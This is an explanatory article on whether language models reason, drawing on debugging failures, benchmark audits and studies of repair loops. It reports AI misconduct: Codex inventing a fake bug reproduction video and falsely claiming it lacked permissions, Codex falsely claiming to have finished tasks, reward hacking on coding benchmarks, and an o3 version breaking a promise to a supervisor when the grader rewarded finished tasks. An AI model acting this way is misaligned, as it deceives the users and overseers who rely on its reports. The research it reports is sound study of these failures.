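# Do language models reason or only produce plausible output? What failures at routine debugging show

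## What the dispute is about and what debugging requires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including program code, one small piece at a time. Programmers now give such models a good deal of their work, and researchers disagree about whether the models reason about the code or only produce text that resembles the work of someone who did. Debugging, the everyday task of finding out why a program misbehaves and correcting it, has become a popular way to test this. Models sometimes fail at it in ways that look bizarre given how fluent their output is. For example, the output may change a line that was already correct, or describe a bug as fixed when it is still there. Critics cite such failures as proof that the models do not understand what they write.

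### How models and coding agents work

Developers first train a model to continue text. They split a very large collection of writing and code into tokens (words or fragments of words), feed in the beginning of a passage, and adjust the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes this training as minimizing the cross-entropy between the text and the model's predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident wrong guess brings a large penalty. The objective has no term for truth or logical consistency. A model may still learn a good deal about both, since tracking what a working program does makes its next line easier to predict.

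Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), a method for training models to write tests and repairs, has a concrete scheme for the tests. The model receives a bug report and must write a test that exposes the bug. An attempt that ends without a valid test scores −0.2. A test that does not fail on the buggy program, or does not pass on the corrected one, scores zero. Only a test that does both can earn more, and its reward grows with how well it separates correct repairs from incorrect ones. That is a sensible target for anyone learning to debug, but tests are imperfect judges. *CodeMidas* (2026), which also trains coding models on test results, cites earlier work documenting incorrect patches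 that a standard benchmark's tests accepted. (A patch is a proposed change to the code meant to fix a bug.)

Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which special markers enclose the trace.

A model on its own can only write text. A coding agent is a model together with a surrounding program, the harness, which lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request to run a command, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns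 a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

The prompt grows with every round and has a maximum size. Both harnesses replace the history with a summary when the prompt nears that limit, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear. An agent that repeats an experiment may have lost the record of having run it, so the repetition alone does not show a failure of logic.

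The usual benchmark for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from twelve public Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent gets the report and the code and must produce a patch without seeing the tests that grade it. Some of these tests fail on the original code and must pass after the patch. Others already pass and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. OpenAI had 93 developers screen a larger pool of tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the final 500 tasks in August 2024. By 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97.0% using only a command line, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had reached its ceiling.

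The 97% score probably overstates Claude Opus 5's debugging ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. About 82 of them had serious flaws, such as a test that looks for a function by a name that isn't in the bug report. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10% for the whole set, or 25 to 50 flawed tasks. A score of 97% means 15 failures in 500 tasks. If Vals AI ran the same tests, Claude Opus 5 passed at least about 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses. Others probably reflect contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

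### One bug in five steps

In *Scientific Debugging*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller treats a failing program the way a scientist treats a puzzling natural phenomenon. The programmer forms a hypothesis about the cause, derives a prediction from it, runs an experiment, and keeps or discards the hypothesis. Zeller's example is a small program called `sample` that should sort the numbers the user types after its name. Given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11.

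Debugging begins with finding a way to reproduce the bug on demand. Here, running `sample 11 14` again is enough. Even this requires a prediction, because someone has to state that the correct output would be 11 and 14 before the actual output counts as wrong.

The next step is fault localization, which means identifying the part of the program that causes the wrong behaviour. Zeller first confirms that the zero is in the program's memory and not just a printing error. Since the zero appears after sorting, it is reasonable to suspect the sorting routine. If that routine is at fault, the data must still be correct when it starts, with a list of 11 and 14 and a length of 2. Zeller stops the program at that point and finds a list of 11, 14 and 0 and a length of 3, so the hypothesis is false.

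To explain the failure, Zeller changes the length from 3 to 2 by hand in the halted program and lets it run on. The output is now correct, so the wrong length causes the failure. The length comes from a variable named `argc`, which is one larger than the count of numbers because it also counts the program's name. The sorting loop therefore covers one memory cell too many, picks up a stray zero, and moves it to the front as the smallest value. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. It is the root cause, the defect that leads to the visible failure.

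The fix is to replace `argc` with `argc - 1`, and the check is to run the program again and confirm that it outputs 11 and 14. Zeller considers the cause proved because the failure occurs with `argc` and disappears with `argc - 1` while everything else stays the same. The check does not prove that the program has no other defects, and in a larger program one would still have to make sure that the patch introduced no new ones.

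The zero on the screen is only the symptom. Zeller's *Fixing the Defect* describes a chain that runs from the defect in the code, through corrupted state that spreads as the program runs, to the failure the user sees. A programmer could hide the failure without fixing the defect by deleting all zeros from the sorted list before printing it. That patch would pass the test with 11 and 14, but it would also delete any real zero a user typed.

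### What would count as reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning, for the purpose of testing, as a search from the input to an answer through intermediate states, where the current state determines both what to do next and when to stop. In symbols, the system computes s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. It chooses each function f based on the previous state and halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition for the input x. Under this definition, following a fixed sequence of steps is not reasoning, however many steps there are.

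Zeller's debugging session fits this description well. When he saw a third entry in the list, he stopped searching the sorting routine and turned to the code that called it. He ended the search when a single change made the failure disappear.

A model or a programmer can also reach a correct answer without any search. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as reproducing a previously seen text nearly token for token, and comprehension as relying on learned associations that survive rewording. A model trained on thousands of off-by-one errors might recognize this one immediately. An experienced programmer might too, like the "debugging gurus" Zeller describes in his opening, who glance at the code and point to the fault. Under this definition, neither has reasoned, even though both are correct.

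A language model produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing intermediate text gets around this limit, because each token becomes input for the next pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps, or an agent that reads the results of its own commands, therefore has at least the means to search.

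Whether a model works from what a program does is an empirical question, and its behaviour on unfamiliar variants is one kind of evidence. Renaming a variable is a semantics-preserving change, meaning that the program still does exactly what it did before, so a system that works from what the program does should still find the bug. Højer formally requires that the model's probabilities for what comes next shift by no more than some small amount ε for every change that preserves the logic. Nwadike and colleagues value variants because they make it harder to succeed from memory.

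The process that leads to an answer is a second source of evidence, and Nwadike and colleagues rank studies by how far they examine it. Studies at the lowest level report only final answers, those at the next publish the traces without testing them, and those at the level above verify the steps. They propose two scores for verified steps. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps, while the verified solution rate counts only traces with no wrong steps. A ten-step trace with one error scores 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. Because the steps may be valid without affecting the answer, they also recommend testing faithfulness, or whether the answer depends on the trace, by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. For coding agents, the log of commands serves the same purpose as a written trace, and anyone can replay it.

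Researchers can also look for reasoning in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning could take place there unseen. They prefer external evidence largely because the companies behind many leading models do not share the internals.

### Three claims that get run together

Someone who says that language models "don't really reason" may mean that they never do, as Højer argues. On Højer's account, a model is a Markov process because it assigns probabilities to the next token based only on the current context. Whatever looks like logic in the output reflects regularities in the training data, and nothing in the training guarantees consistency. The argument depends mainly on this missing guarantee, since the Markov description would fit any computer with finite memory, including one that checks proofs without error.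 Højer adds that even a successful invariance test would show only that the model's mapping from input to output is stable. On that view, no debugging result could show that models reason, and a failed repair illustrates the view more than it supports it.

A weaker claim is that models reason unreliably, or only on familiar material. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the evidence for such failures but take no position on whether models reason as people do. They distinguish weaknesses that come from how models are built, weaknesses confined to a particular domain, and cases where performance looks adequate but gets worse when the task is varied slightly. Much of the work they collect tested models as old as GPT-4. Because the claim is about degree, it can be true of one model but no longer hold for its successor.

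The third claim is that training optimizes output to look right. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training scores are stand-ins for what developers want, with passing tests standing in for working code and user ratings for helpfulness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most of the misbehaviour of current models to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and finds no deliberate sabotage in it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks. A model that can debug well might still report success when stuck if such reports had received high scores in training. If so, the worst failures should occur where graders had trouble checking the work, whereas a model limited to familiar material should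 do worst on unusual code.

### The argument from failure

Debugging comes up in this dispute partly because it is ordinary work. Nobody is surprised when a system fails at a research problem, but working programmers routinely fix off-by-one errors. A fix is also easier to check than an essay or advice because one can run the program, although tests are imperfect. Wrong explanations, however, are very easy to write. A confident paragraph blaming Zeller's sorting routine would have read as well as the true account, and only inspecting the data passed to the routine would have shown that it was wrong.

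Some people who make the argument stop at the fourth line below. Others carry on to the end.

1. Competent programmers routinely find and fix ordinary bugs, and they do it by reasoning about what the program does.
2. Language models sometimes fail on such bugs in ways that a competent programmer would not.
3. A system that understood the code would not fail in those ways. (This premise moves from performance, what a system does on a given occasion, to competence, what it is able to do.)
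4. Therefore the models do not understand the code, and their successes come from producing text that resembles correct solutions.
5. General intelligence requires the understanding that the models lack.
6. More computation, more data and larger models, without new ideas, will make the text more convincing and will not supply that understanding.
7. Therefore scaling alone will not yield general intelligence.

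## Two chat conversations in which the model went in circles

The second part of that argument, that models fail in ways a competent programmer would not, rests partly on anecdotes. Two from 2025 describe chats in which a model kept making confident proposals but never got closer to a working program.

### A bug that only appeared on the build server

A programmer who writes as lionkor set up a guessing game for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. The programmer had a bug in mind, and the model had to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In the prompt, the programmer warned the model not to go down any path without first confirming it.

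The bug came from real work, where some tests passed on the programmer's machine but failed on the build server, the computer that assembles and tests the release version. The release build assumed a different locale, the setting that governs how a computer writes dates and numbers. English settings put a point before the decimals, whereas German settings use a comma. Under German settings, a program that reads "1.5" may treat the point as a thousands separator and continue with 15. It doesn't crash, because 15 is also a valid number.

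DeepSeek-R1 began well. It ruled out crashes, problems with stored state, and unusual inputs. It then established that a computation was consistently producing output with the right form but the wrong content. It narrowed the cause to a quirk of the programming language or framework (the ready-made code a program builds on), and the programmer confirmed this.

A good next question would have been whether the result depended on the machine's settings. The program was in C#, which by default reads and writes numbers according to those settings, but the model never asked about the language or the platform. It guessed floating-point errors, the tiny inaccuracies in how computers store fractions. When told no, it went through other textbook bugs: comparing two objects by identity instead of content, bad timing between parallel tasks, and off-by-one loops.

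The most telling mistake is in the reasoning trace, where the model wrote that the user had said the bug was not a framework quirk. The user had confirmed that it was one, and had said no only to floating-point errors. The model apparently applied that "no" to all framework quirks and never corrected the mistake.

lionkor's verdict was that the model "wasn't reasoning, it was assembling sentences that sounded like debugging". On this account, off-by-one errors come up constantly in text about bugs and misconfigured server locales rarely do, so the model favoured likely words over likely causes. lionkor adds that every model the programmer uses daily has the same flaws, and that they come from the architecture.

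One session with one model is weak evidence for a claim about architecture. The game was also harder than the real job, because anyone assigned this bug would know from the start that the tests pass on one machine and fail on another, which points to a difference between the machines. DeepSeek-R1 had to discover that, and being told that the bug was consistent may have misled it, since the bug was consistent only on the build server. lionkor also faults the model for not asking "Why?" after a rejected guess, but the rules did not allow that question. Still, none of this excuses the model for losing track of the confirmed answer, which was still in the conversation.

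### Two bugs that take turns

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the other example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A user who is having a model write a program finds a bug and asks for a fix. The model agrees effusively and introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, the model apologizes and brings back the first one, and so on. When Sutskever raised the question of how this was possible, he said, "I'm not sure." It puzzled him because the same models do so well on difficult evaluations.

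Sutskever had two possible explanations. The one he called more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused, so they fail at basic things. He also suspects that developers inadvertently base reinforcement learning tasks on the evaluations they want the next model to do well on. Developers have to choose these tasks, whereas the first stage of training used all the text available. If models also generalize poorly from what they practise, they will score well on evaluations and still make mistakes in ordinary use. He compares them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, and he would expect a classmate who did well after 100 hours to have the better career.

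Sutskever describes a pattern without naming a model or program, and there is no logged session to examine, so the example cannot show how often the loop occurs or which models still fall into it. His explanations can still be tested, because they imply different results. If the model focuses too narrowly on the latest complaint, it should do better when the user describes both bugs in one message and asks for a version with neither. If the cause is training aimed at evaluations, loops should be rarer in work that resembles the evaluations, such as bug reports from public Python projects, than in a user's half-finished web app.

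### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

The model may have gone in circles for a more mundane reason, such as having no way to run the code in a plain chat. A programmer who had to fix a program just by reading it, and who heard about each failure from someone else, might also replace one bug with another.

Models also tend to agree with their users. This tendency fits the effusive tone of Sutskever's example, but the user in his story is right both times, so the model should agree that there is a bug. The error is in its edit. The tendency to agree explains even less of lionkor's session, where the model contradicted something the user had said.

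A third possibility is that, after several failed repairs, broken code and mistaken explanations make up much of the context, the text the model works from. A system trained to continue text may then produce more of the same.

The model may also rank rare causes too low. Trying common causes first is sensible, and experienced programmers do it too, but the ranking has to change as answers come in. If locale problems cause 2% of such bugs, and the answers so far have excluded causes that account for 90%, the chance that the locale is to blame has risen to 20%. A model that keeps proposing variations on the excluded causes has not made that adjustment.

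One could test these explanations by saving a conversation just before the relapse and continuing it several times, changing one thing each time. The changes could be letting the model run the tests, giving it the same program in a new chat without the earlier messages, replacing the user's complaint with a neutral request to review the code, or restating everything the user has confirmed. If only the new chat prevents the relapse, the earlier messages caused it. If the model repeats the same wrong guess even in the new chat, it more likely ranked the possible causes badly. Neither anecdote includes such a comparison, but researchers have run parts of it.

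### Does repair get worse with each attempt?

The idea that models get worse at fixing a bug the longer they work on it owes much to *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025). Adnan and Kuhn gave eighteen models the short Python exercises of the HumanEval benchmark, with one attempt to write each function and up to five to repair it. They modelled effectiveness at attempt t as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the share solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay, so effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a λ of 1.33, it halved about every half attempt, and for Codestral 22B about every two attempts. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 93.9% of the functions correctly on the first attempt and reached 100% within about two attempts, so there was no decay curve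 to fit.

"Decay" suggests that the model deteriorates, but the success rate could fall without that. The first point on the curve measures success at writing a function, and the later points measure success at repairing one, which is a different task. The easy problems also drop out first. Suppose a model is given 100 programs and has a 90% chance per attempt of fixing each of one half and a 10% chance of fixing each of the other half. It will fix about 50 of the 100 at the first attempt, 9 of the remaining 50 at the second, and 4 or 5 of the remaining 41 at the third. The success rate falls from 50% to 18% to 11%, although the model's chance of fixing any given program hasn't changed. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), an earlier paper that found the same curve in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model, partly explains it this way. GPT-4 had almost nothing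 left to gain by the third attempt, and the paper suggests that stronger models fix what they can early and leave few problems they can solve.

A recent experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.4-mini attempt each of 75 real bugs from Python projects six times. The agent could run the tests that revealed the bug, and 268 of 449 attempts (about 60%) succeeded. When Ye and colleagues retried each of the 181 failures from the original code with the original prompt, 29.8% succeeded. The agent had no memory of the first attempt, so it could not have deteriorated. The success rate halved because the failed attempts were more often on hard bugs.

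Adnan and Kuhn found some evidence that a record of failed attempts makes debugging harder for the model. They cleared the conversation partway through and let the model start again from the problem statement, with the same total number of attempts. The share of problems solved rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Devstral 24B solved one problem more or one fewer, depending on when it restarted. *The Debugging Decay Index* therefore supports the cluttered-context explanation mainly for small models with a lot of room to improve.

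*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolated the effect by planting errors in a model's own history. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the task was to look up numbers and keep a running sum. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, which counts somewhat against this explanation for lionkor's session. However, keeping a running sum is very different from diagnosing a bug, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* also cites work in which models that took a wrong turn in conversation did not recover.

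With newer agents, a record of failure seems to do no harm and may help. When Ye and colleagues added the transcript of the failed attempt to the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 39.2% of the failures. The gain over a plain retry was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval largely rules out serious harm. Some failed attempts had ended with the agent declaring the job done without editing anything, and fewer retries ended this way when the agent had the transcript, which may explain part of the benefit. Results for fresh starts are also weaker than in 2025. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found that giving an agent a fresh context changed how it failed but did not raise its success rate, though with only 20 attempts per condition the study could have missed a modest benefit.

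### Loops on record

The loop Sutskever described does appear in logs. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, by having them review C++ contest programs repeatedly. In each round, the model received the current program and a prompt saying that the program might or might not contain bugs. The model could not run any code and had no record of earlier rounds.

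In one logged case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the expression `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, and in the next round changed it back. Both explanations read like competent diagnoses, but each contradicts its edit. The first gives `l - k + 1` as the correct length, though the edit removed it, and the second gives reasons against `l - k + 1`, though the edit restored it. This case is much better evidence than lionkor's own session for lionkor's complaint about sentences that sound like debugging.

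The model in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment had no user to agree with and no history of wrong attempts, so loops can occur without either. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable next token, so the same program always led to the same edit. Once the model returned to an earlier version, it therefore repeated the same edits forever. It is less clear why the model edited working code at all, which it often did. When it could make one small edit per round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct program in 29.3% of rounds in runs that began with correct code. In runs that began with faulty code, it repaired a faulty program in only 2.3% of rounds. Loops were less common when it rewrote the whole file.

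Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B that corresponds to the model's judgement that code has a bug. Shifting the states one way along this direction made the model report more problems. Shifting them the other way stopped it from editing at all, so correct programs stayed correct but faulty ones went unrepaired. The edits therefore depend on something like an internal judgement about the code, but that judgement is very unreliable.

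Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, came closest to the experiment that would separate the explanations. For each of 27 small Python tasks, they saved one faulty and one correct program, then varied only the information the model received with the program. When Qwen2.5-14B received the correct program with a test report on the faulty one, it broke the program in 34 of 135 trials, compared with 4 when the report was on the correct program. In one task, the faulty program was a cipher that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4. When the smaller Qwen2.5-7B received the correct program with the report on the faulty one, it changed the shift back to 12 in all five trials.

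A user could trigger this relapse by pasting in yesterday's error message. But some of the damage apparently came from a long, unhelpful prompt and an implied request to change something, not from the outdated report itself. With neutral filler text of the same length, the 14B model still broke 17 of 135 correct programs, compared with 34 with the outdated report, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

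Gao and colleagues also give a formula for when to stop. Let q be the share of programs that are currently correct, α the chance that another round repairs a faulty one, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another round changes q by (1 − q)α − qβ, so it does harm on average once q exceeds α/(α + β). The rates above put this threshold at only 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Qwen2.5-14B, which repaired 120 of 135 faulty programs when given current test reports, the threshold is about 97% with those reports and about 93% without any. Most of the contrast between the two studies must therefore come from the models and the tasks rather than from test feedback.

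Models can reintroduce problems they had fixed even when they get feedback from a checking tool. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, followed Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large as they repaired configuration files for cloud servers, with an automatic security checker reporting problems after each round. They report checks that flipped back and forth between pass and fail in 28.5% of 5,968 repair histories. That figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results, because every such flip includes a change from pass to fail, and they found such a change between consecutive rounds in only 13.8% of the histories. The safer figure is 3.3%, which counts only unambiguous cases.

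### Agents that can run tests

Modern agents fix nearly as many bugs without running tests, which suggests that the loops did not come mainly from being unable to run the code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The agents resolved 69.75% on average when they could run tests freely, and 68.5% when they were told not to and the projects' dependencies were missing. Because Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, they repeated part of the experiment with test commands blocked, and it resolved 63 of 100 bugs instead of 67.

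The tasks are public, so contamination may have helped the agents do without tests. The reports also describe faults that someone can find by reading the code. Reading the code was not enough to find lionkor's bug, because the code does not show the server's settings. The only experiment that mattered was running the tests on the server, or at least asking about the server. Still, Lin and colleagues' results make it hard to blame failed repairs in general on a lack of test results. When the two agents failed both with and without test access, their own tests had passed at some point in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex, so running tests had often made a wrong repair look correct.

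What an agent does with the results seems to matter more. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by agents built on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents worked in a terminal, and not all of their tasks were debugging. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in failed and successful runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The most common source of failure, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption. One agent saw a message that the program `sudo` was not found, concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and built everything in the wrong place. This resembles DeepSeek-R1's misreading of a "no", except that this agent could have checked its conclusion.

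Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents did once a run was beyond recovery. In 24% of failed runs, the agents mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, and in 15% they mostly repeated the same approach. The annotators identified in hindsight when a run had passed recovery, so these figures describe failed runs and don't show that an agent in trouble usually fails to recover. In 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

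By late 2026 the typical failure looks more like getting stuck than alternating between two bugs. *SWE-Residual* (2026) had agents take over unfinished work from an earlier agent. In failed runs, they repaired between 10.4% and 20.1% of the failing tests and broke almost none of the passing ones, the opposite of Sutskever's pattern. Their weakness was accepting the earlier agent's work. In samples of 30 failed runs per agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash each identified the inherited defect and tried to repair it in at most two runs. Another agent did so in 11 of 30, but it still ended 58.9% of its failed runs with the same tests failing as at the start.

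Relapses still occur. Ye and colleagues ran the full test suites on their successful retries and found that GPT-5.4-mini had more often broken something else when it had seen earlier test output. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also notes that repeated attempts can return to the same place in the code or repeat the same wrong repair. Asking the agent to check its work again changed few patches, but varying the opening instructions on how to approach the problem led to repairs that complemented each other. This fits the idea that a model without outside direction keeps considering the same few likely causes, and that a change of approach can bring up others.

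Successful retries should be interpreted as cautiously as failed ones, because a model that succeeds after reading an error report has not necessarily used it to work out what went wrong. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied programs that control robots and gave the model feedback after 252 failures. Feedback helped more than trying again without it, but feedback from a different failure worked about as well as feedback on the actual one, and so did a fixed piece of advice for each task.

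## An invented reproduction of a bug

The models that alternated between two bugs were wrong about the code. In 2025, a coding agent gave a wrong answer and then produced false evidence for it.

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking Codex, around the middle of 2025, when a bug had entered a program. He thinks the model was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. The bug affected how the interface responded to a user, and the program had no tests. Luu gave Codex two dates and asked it to find the commit between them that had introduced the bug. (A commit is one saved set of changes to the code.)

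### What the search would have involved

The usual method is bisection. Suppose there are 1,000 commits between the two dates. The programmer confirms that the bug is absent at the start and present at the end, then tries the version in the middle. If the bug is there, one of the first 500 commits introduced it; otherwise, one of the later 500 did. Each trial halves the range, so ten are enough for up to 1,024 commits. Git, the program most developers use to store commits, has a command that picks the versions and can run a test on each, but Luu says it wouldn't work here. Without a test, someone has to build each version, start it, click through the steps that trigger the bug and look at the screen.

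If one trial gives the wrong result, the search continues in the wrong half of the commits and never returns to the right one. If each trial is right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A careful programmer therefore finishes by testing the suspect commit and the one just before it, to confirm that the suspect introduced the bug.

Codex immediately named a commit from after the end date, when the bug already existed. A bisection can't give that answer, because it only tests commits within its starting range. When Luu objected, Codex named one or two more commits that were obviously not responsible, and then a plausible one. Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory. Codex replied that it had written a test, and that the test confirmed that the commit caused the bug.

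Luu then asked for a video of the complete application in the project's normal browser test environment. Codex replied that it lacked the permissions for that, which Luu calls a lie, and offered a video made with Playwright, a tool for scripting a web browser. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu felt something was wrong, so he tried to reproduce the bug by hand before and after the commit, and found that "the whole thing was a fabrication". Codex had built an artificial browser environment that simulated the bug.

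### Why inability explains only part of it

The best evidence a debugger can offer is a failure that comes and goes with a single change. Zeller relied on this kind of evidence, and the video imitated it. The case seems like a more elaborate example of what lionkor complained about, sentences that sound like debugging.

Faking the reproduction still required many of the skills that a real one does. Codex had to work out what the bug looked like to a user, write something that behaved correctly in one recording and wrongly in the other, and script a browser to record both versions.

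Codex's behavior may still be partly due to inability. Getting an old version of a large application to run can be harder than writing a small web page, and programmers often build a stripped-down page to demonstrate a bug, which is legitimate as long as the page runs the suspected code. Codex may have failed to start the real application, built a substitute, and reported on the substitute as if it were the real application. Luu's post doesn't include the session's log, so readers can't check whether the reasoning trace contains a plan to deceive him.

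Inability doesn't explain why the agent presented a fake reproduction instead of reporting that it was stuck. Training might explain it, if claims of success had scored well. NIST, the US standards agency, defines reward hacking as a model in training converging on an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard bug succeeds with probability p, and a fake gets past the grader with probability q. If both earn the same reward, training favours the fake whenever q is larger than p. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, faking earns five times as much reward on average. Running the agent's test on the real program with and without the bug, as ExecCritic's grader does, brings q close to zero, but reading a report or watching a video does not.

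This account predicts more cheating on harder tasks, where p is small. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the reasoning trace contained an explicit rationale, which suggests that the models often treated the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Closing simple loopholes cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not fall, so at least some of the cheating was probably unnecessary.

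### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whether it is pursuing the right result or a good grade, because a well-designed grader rewards the right result. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

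They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, about a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each style appeared. One choice was between building a Python list with a loop and building it with an equivalent one-line expression called a comprehension.

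Let R be the share of solutions that use comprehensions. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users wanted comprehensions too, and write them for that reason. Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds for their main results, which still shows a change when a style is already very common or very rare.

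To check the method, they trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. The measure identified the right party in most cases, except for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership instead, how much the versions favored one side over the other changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

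Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had broken its promise at about the same high rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

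Højmark and colleagues include a transcript from this experiment, which they say they cherry-picked, in which the reasoning trace reads "This is explicit deception" just before the model breaks its promise. Such a system produces output to look right, as the critics say, but it does so using a representation of what the grader checks and how that differs from what the developers want. If Codex's video came about the same way, it would be poor evidence that the model couldn't tell a real reproduction from a fake one.

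It is uncertain whether the invented reproduction had that origin. These were intermediate versions of an older model, and none of the experiments involved faking a reproduction. The rise in reward-seeking was also weaker, and the evidence for it mixed, on the agentic programming exercises, the closest of the main test sets to what Luu asked for. Training that explicitly taught models to cheat raised the comprehension gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, so the effect varies a good deal between models. But there are signs of something similar in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.8's internal states showed awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

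### How often current agents cheat

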